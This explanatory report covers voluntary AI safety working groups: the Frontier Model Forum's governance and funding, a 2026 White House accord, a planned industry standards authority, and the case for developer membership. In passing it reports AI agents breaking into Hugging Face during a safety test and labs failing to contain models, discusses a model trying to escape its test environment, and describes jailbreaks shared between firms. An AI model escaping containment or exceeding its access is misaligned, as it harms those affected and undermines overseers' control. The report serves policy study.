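# Standing AI safety working groups that include AI developers: membership, voluntary commitments and effects

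## What these groups are and how they arose

A standing AI safety working group is a body with continuing membership and regular meetings in which competing AI companies agree on safety practices, share information about risks and make voluntary commitments. These commitments are public promises that no law requires the companies to make or keep. Some groups admit only frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Others include government officials, academics or civil-society organisations. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, was founded in 2023. A newer group formed after six companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, and three of the six have been planning another body to set safety standards for the industry.

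Supporters and sceptics of these groups disagree mainly about whether membership changes what companies do. Members test their models, publish policies and hire auditors, but a company may do all of this for reasons unrelated to its membership.

### How they differ from pledges, lobbies, committees and regulators

A working group differs from a one-off pledge because its members continue to meet. In November 2026 six countries and ten AI companies endorsed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to permit some independent testing of their models, to give early warnings and to shut systems down when they go wrong. More signatories may still join, but signing such a declaration does not by itself create a body that meets again to ask what each signatory has done.

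Trade associations also meet regularly, and their members are often rivals, but one of their main jobs is to lobby lawmakers on their members' behalf. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce and allows them to lobby. The Forum says it does not lobby, so it differs from a trade association in its conduct rather than its legal form. Its member firms can still lobby on their own.

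Companies in a working group decide what they themselves will do, whereas members of a government advisory committee answer officials' questions without making commitments for their employers.

A regulator can compel companies to act. On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety duties for frontier AI companies and propose a new regulator to enforce them, with "significant penalties" for non-compliance. The announcement did not include draft legislation, a start date or a threshold for deciding which companies the duties would cover, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A government body that works with AI companies is not necessarily a regulator. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads evaluations of unreleased models from Google, Microsoft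 and xAI, but it does so under an agreement the companies reached with the Trump administration, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

A self-regulatory organisation falls between a working group and a regulator. It is an industry-run body that sets rules for its members and can discipline them, often under a public regulator. The usual American example is FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

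### Three kinds of membership

The Frontier Model Forum admits only developers, and its member firms pay its fees and fill its board. Its three tasks are to identify best practices and support the writing of standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. It concentrates on severe risks to public safety, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. For membership, the Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. This test is looser than requiring developers to match the current leader, and the Forum says it chose it to include more of the firms that could contribute.

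Meetings under the White House accord of 29 September 2026 bring together AI developers and government. President Trump signed the accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended the White House meeting but did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence".) The one-page text, which has no legal force, commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee. The accord is more than a pledge because the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards and best practices.

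They have met at least once since, on 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies, with SpaceX now in place of xAI. The White House announced deadlines afterwards. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. One follow-up meeting is weak evidence that the group will last, but one-off pledges usually lack a shared timetable. The European Union may have a similar group. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI have reportedly been invited to join a task force on carrying out the code, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

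Mixed-membership groups include academics and civil-society organisations as well as developers. The most relevant example is Partnership on AI, which is older than the Frontier Model Forum. In an early account of its plans, the Forum named Partnership on AI among the "multi-stakeholder efforts" it hoped to support, and described its own role as "one vehicle" for discussion across organisations. The Forum's founders evidently saw a developers-only group as a supplement to the mixed ones.

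### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 accord

The current groups began with a request from government. COSSA's *White House Secures Commitments from Leading AI Companies for Safer AI Development* reports that the Biden White House brought together Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on 21 July 2023. The companies made eight promises, which included a pledge to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared standards for frontier AI safety. This pledge is the second in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, and the same passage mentions future technical working groups on matters of particular concern.

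The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out that the promises were non-binding and covered only forthcoming models. More precisely, promises that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful than the company's most advanced existing model. The companies intended their promises to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House also treated them as an interim step before legislation.

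*AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year*, a 2024 news article, reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, after signing a promise to the White House to regulate themselves. This sequence is equally consistent with the White House having prompted the companies to create the Forum and with the companies having promised something they were already doing.

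At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a second, larger set of promises. Sixteen organisations agreed to them, including Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, Mistral of France and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each was to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, before the next summit in France. The text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), created no new body and repeated the 2023 promise "to work toward information sharing" between companies. In March 2025 the Forum's member firms set up a standing arrangement for this by signing an information-sharing agreement among themselves.

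Events in 2026 pushed governments and AI companies much closer together. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine frontier models before their release (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in early August the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the rules. By then OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the code-hosting company Hugging Face during a safety test. *AI Round-Up* (2026), by the law firm Fladgate, reports that in September Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed failures to contain their models. That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development,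 outside evaluators with permanent access to the labs, and a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could coordinate on safety standards.

Two projects came out of that month. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with other developers on a standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Information, a technology news outlet, then published details from people familiar with the plan. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) repeated them but warned that Stan's own outlet had not verified them. According to those details, the three companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would be modeled on FINRA and set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight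 but were now proceeding without it, so the authority, unlike FINRA, would not answer to a public regulator. The reports did not explain how it would enforce its standards.

According to another version of the same reporting, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a draft executive order for a public-private regulator stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did any more. The companies' reason for going ahead alone therefore matters when judging whether they or the government were leading.

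The accord was the second project. OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns at the end of September. On Fladgate's account, this prompted Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to convene the meeting at which the six executives signed. Zuckerberg and Huang, who were among them, had resisted a regulator but seem to have been willing to accept a voluntary text. The accord does allow for its measures to become law later, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

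Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Its members are officials, and it has 120 days to send the president its recommendations. The working group consists of the task force's meetings with the signatories.

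### Terms for judging their effect

*Additionality* is the part of a company's action that would not have happened without the group or commitment. If Anthropic hires an outside evaluator by the accord's deadline, little of that will be additional, because Amodei had already called for outside evaluators earlier in the month he signed.

A *selection effect* is a difference between members and non-members that existed before the members joined, so membership did not cause it. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris call, while Google and Meta did not. If Anthropic and OpenAI turn out to allow more independent testing than Google and Meta, this may be because the companies that signed were already willing to allow it.

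*Free-riding* means benefiting from other firms' safety efforts without making one's own. A developer that skips a month of testing before release reaches the market first and still benefits from the public trust its rivals have earned by testing.

*Capture* happens when a body meant to serve the public starts to favour the interests of the industry it deals with. The planned standards authority would be captured if it designed tests that its founders could pass cheaply but smaller or open-source developers could not afford. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, gave a related warning that AI companies seeking antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation could look like "moat digging", which means protecting a market position against newcomers.

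A *legislative threat* is a credible prospect that government will impose binding rules if voluntary action fails. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, created one in October 2026 when he said that the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026). This gives developers a reason to build a convincing system of their own first. Such a prospect is hard to make credible. Only weeks earlier, according to 李, Congress was moving slowly ahead of the November elections and the White House was not pressing for new AI rules.

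### Three views of developer membership

One view is that including developers helps, because they have the models, the engineers and the incident records, and standards written without them may miss how the systems work. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* adds that companies can revise a voluntary arrangement as fast as the technology changes. If this view is right, companies should behave differently after joining, even where no law is expected.

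Others think including developers does harm, because it lets firms draft the standards they must meet and gives officials an excuse to wait. A person who had taken part in the Forum's work told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about risk by setting up a new mechanism, which may not solve the problem. If these critics are right, we would expect laws to come later or be weaker, rivals to face higher barriers, and members to change little about how they treat their own models.

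The remaining view is that including developers helps only when there is outside pressure from a legislature, an auditor or an enforcement agency. The Cato Institute mentions the argument that the FTC could punish companies that break public promises, and the FTC's chairman co-leads the task force. If so, members' conduct should improve when the pressure is credible and worsen when it fades. The accord offers an early test, because its last announced deadline for the companies, 31 January 2027, falls within about a day of the task force's deadline for advising the president on what, if anything, to make compulsory.

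## Who sits in the groups, who pays and who decides

The founders of a standing working group must decide who may join, how many seats companies get, who pays, who chairs and how many votes a decision needs. They must also decide whether outsiders can read the minutes, what happens to a member that breaks the rules, and how a member can leave. These choices determine how easily a company can block requests it does not want to carry out. The Frontier Model Forum has made some of its choices public. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not announced equivalent rules for their planned standards authority.

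### How the Frontier Model Forum works

In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nvidia and xAI, which later signed the White House accord, were not listed. Amazon and Microsoft belonged to the Forum but did not sign it.

A company that wants to join the Forum must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also have a record on safety. The Forum expects it to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, to publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks, and to support outside research, including third-party evaluations. The company needs internal reviews that could delay or suspend a model's release, but it does not have to show that it has ever delayed one. It must also take part in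 the Forum's workshops and help fund its safety work for at least three years.

Entry criteria like these can change a company's behaviour before it joins, if it writes its first safety guidelines in order to get in. They also create a selection effect, because developers that already publish guidelines and let outsiders test their models can join easily, while those that do neither stay out. Members would then look more careful than non-members even if the Forum had no effect on them. To show that the criteria changed behaviour, one would need to find a company that adopted a practice because it wanted to join.

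Siviq's *Form 990, Part VI, Section A, Line 6* reproduces the Forum's annual non-profit tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, its first year of operation. The Forum is a Delaware corporation with one class of voting members, each of which appoints one director. A newcomer therefore applies to an organisation run by its competitors.

The board had five voting directors at the time. They were Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, and four others, the same number as the founding firms. The Forum reported that Meserole worked full time and that the other four each spent an average of one hour a week on its business. It also classed four of the five directors as "independent". On this form, the word mainly means that a director takes no pay from the organisation and does no significant business with it, so an independent director can still work for one of the Forum's members.

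The Forum has a policy on conflicts of interest. Directors sign a statement every year that they have read the policy and will follow it, and some must disclose financial interests and family ties. Such policies work best when a director with a conflict can leave the decision to colleagues without one. But if the board discussed how much testing a developer should do before releasing a model, nearly every director's employer would have a stake in the answer.

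Member firms supply almost all the money. According to Siviq, the Forum received $2.0 million in membership dues in that first year and about $1,100 from other sources. It spent $1.03 million, including about $402,000 on staff, $202,000 on legal fees and $165,000 on advertising, and made no grants. Meserole started in October 2023 and the first employee under him started in March 2024, which helps explain why almost half the income was left over. The return does not list each firm's fee. Equal payments from the four founders would be $500,000 each, which matches the amount the Forum was still owed at the end of the year, but the firms may have paid different amounts.

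A body that depends on its members' fees has a reason to avoid upsetting them. If six members pay equally, one departure removes a sixth of the budget. The three-year funding commitment reduces this pressure but does not remove it. A firm that dislikes a recommendation in its first year has already promised to pay for two more years, but it may then decline to renew.

The return also supports the Forum's statement that it does not lobby. The Forum answered yes when asked whether its only lobbying expenses were in-house and totaled $2,000 or less.

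Much of the Forum's work takes place in workstreams, which bring together staff from the member firms. In June 2025 the Forum listed four, on AI and biology, AI and cyberattacks, AI security, and safety frameworks. By March 2026 it had added one on AI and nuclear risks and renamed the safety frameworks one "Frontier Frameworks". These workstreams fit the Forum's focus on severe risks to public safety. None is named after the wider risks to society, such as effects on jobs or public debate, that applicants must acknowledge to join. The Forum also runs a research fund and an information-sharing arrangement, and this report covers their results under the record of joint problem-solving.

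An advisory board could have given outsiders some influence over this agenda. When the Frontier Model Forum launched in 2023, it promised to establish one "over the coming months", with members from a range of backgrounds, to help guide its strategy and priorities. In 2024 it was still writing about the board in the future tense, saying its work would "be informed by" a global advisory board that included leaders from academia and civil society. This was a slightly weaker role than guiding strategy. By September 2026 the Forum described its governance without mentioning an advisory board. There is no clear public sign that it ever appointed one, though the omission from a web page does not prove that none existed.

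Even without votes, advisers could have seen plans early, suggested subjects that the member firms preferred to avoid, and resigned publicly if the firms ignored them. The only people known to oversee the Forum are its executive director and the firms' representatives.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a new American standards body in July 2026. He wanted the US government to back it, either as a public-private partnership or as a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The version Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took forward lacked that backing, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

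Hassabis expected the body to test the most powerful models before their release. Its funding would "likely mostly come from industry", he wrote, as quoted in The Straits Times, because it would need excellent technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. Such a body would probably cost much more than the Forum did in its first year. If the three founders paid for most of it, they would be funding the organisation that judged their own models. A regulator can reduce this problem by charging a levy that companies must pay whether or not they like its decisions, but a voluntary body can only ask its members to commit money in advance.

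According to 李, the authority would specify how the companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made, in addition to its work on testing, incident reporting and auditors. This could matter a great deal, because a company can meet a vague commitment with little effort. For example, a company that has promised to test its models "before release" can comply by running a brief test the day before. If the authority specified which tests to run and how many weeks to allow for them, outsiders could check whether the company had complied.

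The working group preparing the authority has discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and science adviser. 李 names Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser to President Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and investor David Friedberg. Possible science advisers include Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, who founded and runs the AI evaluation non-profit METR. The companies have approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, according to ETV Bharat. They had not formally contacted everyone on the list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

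Well-known leaders from outside the three companies might be more willing to challenge them because they would have their own reputations to protect, but they can still have ties to the industry. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. As science adviser, he would have links both to a company whose models the authority judged and to the government's testers. It is unclear from the published accounts who would appoint the chief executive and who could dismiss them. If the founding companies could do both, a famous chief executive would have less freedom than their reputation suggests.

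The companies have not settled who would belong to the authority. According to 李, the authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment. Meta and many developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, are not expected to be in the first round, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The reports do not explain how the authority would apply its standards to a developer that had never agreed to them. This could be a problem with Meta. ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products.

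It is also unclear whether the authority would test models itself. Some members of the working group think the Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacks the resources to examine increasingly complex models, and some want to add to the tests it already runs. The two bodies have not agreed on how to divide the work. A company whose model was tested by both might emphasise the more favourable result, and some risks could go untested if each body relied on the other.

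The authority's enforcement powers remain unknown, and it does not appear to have launched. A news aggregator has described it as launched, but as of 1 December 2026 no reliable source had confirmed this or any appointment to its leadership.

### How seats and votes combine

The Forum's tax return does not show how many votes its board needs to pass a measure. This made little practical difference in the first year, because the member firms' appointees apparently held four of the five seats, enough for either a simple or a two-thirds majority. In a mixed group, the voting rule can matter as much as the number of company seats.

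The table is based on a hypothetical group with 12 seats. AI companies hold some of them, and academics, officials and civil-society organisations hold the rest. All 12 members vote, and the chair has no extra vote. A simple majority takes 7 votes and a two-thirds majority takes 8. Under consensus, a measure passes only if nobody objects.

| Company seats | Simple majority (7 votes) | Two-thirds majority (8 votes) | Consensus |
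|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 12 | Companies can pass or block a measure alone. The 4 others need 3 company votes to pass one and 2 to block one. | Companies can pass or block a measure alone. The 4 others need 4 company votes to pass one and 1 to block one. | Any one member can block. Neither side can pass a measure alone. |
| 6 of 12 | Either side can block alone. Each needs 1 vote from the other side to pass a measure. | Either side can block alone. Each needs 2 votes from the other side to pass a measure. | Any one member can block. Neither side can pass a measure alone. |
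| 3 of 12 | The 9 others can pass or block a measure alone. Companies need 4 other votes to pass one and 3 to block one. | The 9 others can pass or block a measure alone. Companies need 5 other votes to pass one and 2 to block one. | Any one member can block. Neither side can pass a measure alone. |

Suppose a 12-seat group is voting on a measure that would require members to report serious incidents within three days, and the companies dislike it. If companies hold 8 seats, the measure needs at least three of their votes to pass by a simple majority, or four to pass by a two-thirds majority. If they hold 3 seats, the other members can pass it under either rule by all voting for it. Under consensus, a single company can block it, even if it holds the only industry seat.

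A two-thirds rule helps whoever opposes a change. If companies held eight seats and outsiders held four, the outsiders would need only one company's vote to stop the others from weakening an existing standard. The rule would also make it harder for the outsiders to introduce a new one.

The choice of chair matters most when the sides have equal numbers of seats. If a group has 6 company seats and 6 others, decides by simple majority and gives its chair an extra vote to break ties, the side that holds the chair can pass measures alone.

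Companies also disagree with one another. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might join academics in voting for common testing standards while Meta votes against. Under majority rule the others could outvote Meta, but under a consensus rule Meta could block the standards.

Even so, a voluntary group has good reason to use consensus. A company that loses a vote can ignore the result or leave, so a majority decision may achieve little unless the members have agreed beforehand to obey it. But a group that needs consensus will tend to adopt standards that its most reluctant member already meets or can easily meet, and these add little to what the other members would have done anyway.

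### The Oxford proposal to limit industry seats

A mixed body can instead limit how many of its members have ties to companies. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), written for the AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, recommended such a limit for a panel that the United Nations was then planning. The panel would have four working groups of 15 to 20 experts each, and no more than three experts in each group (15 to 20 per cent) could have ties to industry. The detailed version of the proposal applies the limit of three to people with ties to industry or civil society, so company experts might get fewer than three places.

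An expert committee of 15 to 20 people would appoint the working groups' members and supply their chairs. Nobody on the committee could currently work for a government or a private company, or receive significant consulting fees from one. Former employees, including those of AI companies, would be eligible. A council of 40 governments would approve the committee's members and the panel's main annual report.

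The working groups would decide by consensus. In the 12-seat example, this would seem to let any of the three industry-linked experts block a report. Morse and colleagues reduce this danger by asking each group to include all credible positions in its report. If an expert from an AI company disputed a risk estimate, the group could print both estimates. The expert committee would then vote on the report, which would need a two-thirds majority to pass. The council could change the wording of the annual report only with a two-thirds majority (27 of the 40 governments). A government that lost the vote could add a footnote recording its dissent.

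Companies could also take part through an industry advisory council of large developers, smaller firms and businesses that use AI. It would meet at least three times a year and comment on drafts of the annual report. Its members could add a footnote to the report if they all agreed on one, but they would have no vote. The proposal includes companies because people in the industry have "unparalleled information" about AI's capabilities and risks, and regular meetings might make them more willing to share it.

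This design suits a panel that writes scientific reports. Including every credible position would not work for a rule such as a three-day deadline for reporting incidents, because members need to know which deadline applies. A group that asks companies for commitments also needs those companies to agree. It could still borrow part of the design by having independent experts draft a standard, which the companies would comment on and then publicly accept or reject.

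### Chairs, minutes, penalties and exit

Even without an extra vote, a chair can influence a group by choosing what it discusses and deciding when it has reached agreement. Under the Oxford proposal, the chair of each working group would come from the independent expert committee and would make the final decision on subjects for special reports. An industry-linked expert could therefore argue against a report on a subject such as failures of AI agents, but could not keep it off the agenda. A company representative who chaired the group might prevent an awkward subject from ever reaching a vote.

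Published minutes would let outsiders see which measures failed as well as which passed. According to Siviq, the Forum kept minutes of its board and committee meetings in its first year, but its tax return does not show whether it published them. It had no whistleblower policy and no independent audit of its accounts that year, which is unsurprising for an organisation that had only just begun to hire. The deadlines the White House announced under the accord do not show whether any company had refused an earlier date or a stricter requirement. Without such information, it is hard to tell whether a group has persuaded its members to do more or recorded what they already planned.

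Companies may be less frank about security flaws if rivals, journalists or attackers can read what they said. A group could withhold the technical details and still publish each proposal, the votes for and against it, and the reasons members gave. The footnotes in the Oxford proposal would provide some of this information by showing disagreement in the finished report.

The Forum's published membership criteria include no penalty for a company that joins and then stops meeting them. The other members might lose respect for the company or ask it to leave, but it could still sell its models. FINRA has much more power over its members, which it can fine, suspend or expel. Because brokerage firms that deal with the American public generally have to belong to FINRA by law, expulsion can put a firm out of business.

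The planned authority would copy FINRA's structure without this legal requirement. It might still gain some influence by certifying auditors, if customers, insurers or investors insisted on an audit by one of them. A developer would then lose business by ignoring the authority's standards. Without such demand, its strongest penalties would probably be public criticism and expulsion, and a company that expected either could resign first.

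Because members can leave easily, there is also a limit to how strict a group can be with those that obey its rules. If a standard would delay a company's next model by two months, the company will weigh the delay against the consequences of quitting. Under the Forum's rules, a company that quits early would break its promise of three years' funding, but that promise does not prevent it from releasing the model.

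## The case for including developers

Supporters of developer membership give four reasons to include developers, even though companies can leave a voluntary group. Developers know things about their models that nobody else knows. They also share some hazards, such as an attack that works on several companies' models. A standing group can change its practices faster than a legislature can change the law. Finally, lawmakers can adopt workable practices that companies have already tried.

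### What Hassabis, Amodei and Wildeford want

Under Hassabis's July 2026 proposal, the standards body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier. Developers would submit those models up to 30 days before launch (The Indian Express, *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*). The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it deceives people or tries to bypass safety measures. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", Hassabis wrote, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States (quoted in ITPro, *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*). *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the body could also slow the industry if necessary.

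Two months later, Amodei (2026) set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* whose main purpose is to slow AI progress. In its second step, "Democratic Coordination", frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives the example of a model that can exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate. Its developer would have to complete specified safety checks before developing it further. The companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they let AI systems improve other AI systems. Amodei accepts that some of this would need government support, including an antitrust waiver.

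He wants companies to do this together because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not. Coordination would give them time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Hassabis and Amodei run organisations that would belong to such groups, but the forecaster Peter Wildeford does not run an AI company. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, he defended voluntary commitments as a step towards law and warned that stronger measures would soon be necessary.

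### Developers' private knowledge

A developer knows how it trained a model, which tests the model failed and what its unreleased successor can do. Outsiders cannot easily work this out. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives a reason why legally required incident reporting would not be enough. Reporting laws apply to events above some threshold of severity, and near misses and false alarms usually fall below it. Suppose a model tries to leave its test environment and engineers stop it within a minute. The developer may have nothing to report because nobody was harmed, but its rivals would want to check whether their own models do the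 same. The Forum thinks companies will share such cases only with people they trust, and will stop if they expect sharing to lead to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

The best objection to including developers is that outsiders can learn what developers know without giving them any say over standards. The first step that Amodei himself proposes would place evaluators from an organisation such as METR inside each company with the access of an employee, much as supervisors work inside some banks. They would check the training process as well as the finished model. METR has also investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so outsiders can study at least some serious failures in detail.

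Developers also lack some of the relevant knowledge. Hassabis wants federal agencies and the US national laboratories to help test for national security risks, presumably because government scientists know more about weapons than Google's engineers do.

Developers' private knowledge is a good reason to consult them and to send outsiders into their offices, but a weak reason to give them votes. It supports membership most strongly for near misses, which engineers may be willing to discuss only in confidence with each other.

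### Shared hazards

A "jailbreak" is an input, often a cleverly worded request, that gets a model to do something its developer has trained it to refuse. If the same jailbreak works on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that discovers it can warn the others before attackers use it on them. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers jailbreaks, tampering with training data, attempts to gain access to models, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security, such as training a model to resist an attack. This should make companies less afraid that their warnings will help a competitor's products.

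Amodei extends the argument from attacks to accidents. He says that incidents similar to the one at Hugging Face, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wants every frontier company to behave as if the OpenAI incident had been its own. A disaster at one company could also turn the public against all of them.

A warning helps more when the companies' models and safeguards are alike. The Forum's paper bases its argument for sharing partly on attacks that work on several members' models, but it gives no example of one. The Forum's agreement so far covers only its six members. An attacker whose method stops working on their models can try it on a model from a company outside the group, which may never have received the warning. The Forum says it wants to bring in other frontier companies.

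### Speed

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that political institutions move very slowly, while AI models had gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A legislature that started drafting a rule at the beginning of that period might have passed it after the systems it described were obsolete. A standing group can replace an outdated test at its next meeting, and Hassabis wants his standards body to update its benchmarks regularly with help from independent experts.

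Governments can sometimes act quickly, however. ITPro notes that the White House had temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns before Hassabis made his proposal. The research group AI Futures has claimed that the US government could require companies to pace their development now, "with essentially no further preparation". A reader of its blog replied that no law allows this. The export ban shows that a government can act within weeks when it already has the legal power, but it does not settle the dispute, because a power to stop exports may not cover what a company trains domestically.

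Voluntary groups can also be slow. The Forum's members took about twenty months from its launch to sign their information-sharing agreement, partly because they needed legal and technical arrangements that protected trade secrets and complied with competition law.

Companies that are free to revise a practice can also weaken it. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition and world politics. He allows that the change may have been justified. But a group that can tighten its standards in a month can loosen them just as quickly, so speed is an advantage only if something makes loosening harder than tightening.

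### Voluntary practice as a trial for law

Lawmakers who regulate a new technology have to guess which harms will occur and which safeguards will work, and a bad guess can be hard to undo. Wildeford cites the US National Environmental Policy Act, under which full environmental reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and delay the clean-energy projects that environmentalists want. He argues that a voluntary trial gives lawmakers evidence that a rule is workable before they impose it. He says airlines first adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and those practices later became the basis for federal rules.

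If a dozen models went through Hassabis's 30-day review as a trial, officials would know whether 30 days was long enough, how often the tests raised false alarms and how many staff they required. Congress could then make the review compulsory with fewer unexpected problems.

Amodei (2026) took a similar approach in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and slower overall development. He presents several of Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps towards following it. The company has already begun working with embedded evaluators.

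Voluntary practices can also gain legal force without a new statute. When someone sues a company for negligence, courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding what counts as reasonable care. Wildeford, drawing on work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, argues that a safeguard most developers use could become the standard by which courts judge the rest. This could put pressure even on developers that never joined a group or signed anything.

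Wildeford also raises the best objection. In 1911 a dam collapsed in Austin, Pennsylvania, killing 78 people, and the state passed its first dam safety law as a result. Learning from failure this way assumes the failure is survivable, and Wildeford thinks the worst AI accidents might not be. Aviation also had decades to turn its habits into rules. If AI systems become dangerous within a few years, the trial period could still be running when the law is needed.

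A trial among willing companies also leaves out the companies that most need a law. Google's experience of submitting models for review would be poor evidence of how a developer would behave if it wanted to hide a dangerous result. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei conceding much of this point. He calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Foreign developers are also a problem for Hassabis. As ITPro observes, the only reason he gives them to submit to an American body is access to the American market, and they would not need the body's approval for that until the tests became compulsory.

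### Two firms and one safeguard

Wildeford describes the competition between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, although both would be better off if both cooperated. An example with invented numbers shows when a group can get its members to cooperate.

Firms A and B each decide whether to adopt a safeguard, such as an extra month of testing before every release. Adopting it costs a firm 4 units and benefits each firm by 3, because fewer accidents mean fewer angry customers and politicians for both. If both firms adopt, each gains 3 from its own safeguard and 3 from its rival's, for a net gain of 2 after the cost. If only A adopts, A loses 1 and B gains 3.

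| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A does not adopt** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If A expects B to adopt a safeguard, A can get 2 by adopting one too or 3 by free-riding, so it free-rides. If A expects B not to adopt, it can get −1 by adopting or 0 by doing nothing, so it does nothing. Adopting leaves A worse off by 1 in both cases, because A gives up 4 and gets back only 3 from its own safeguard. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 2.

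A discussion between A and B does not change these numbers. Even if they sincerely agree that both should adopt, each would still gain 1 by breaking the agreement.

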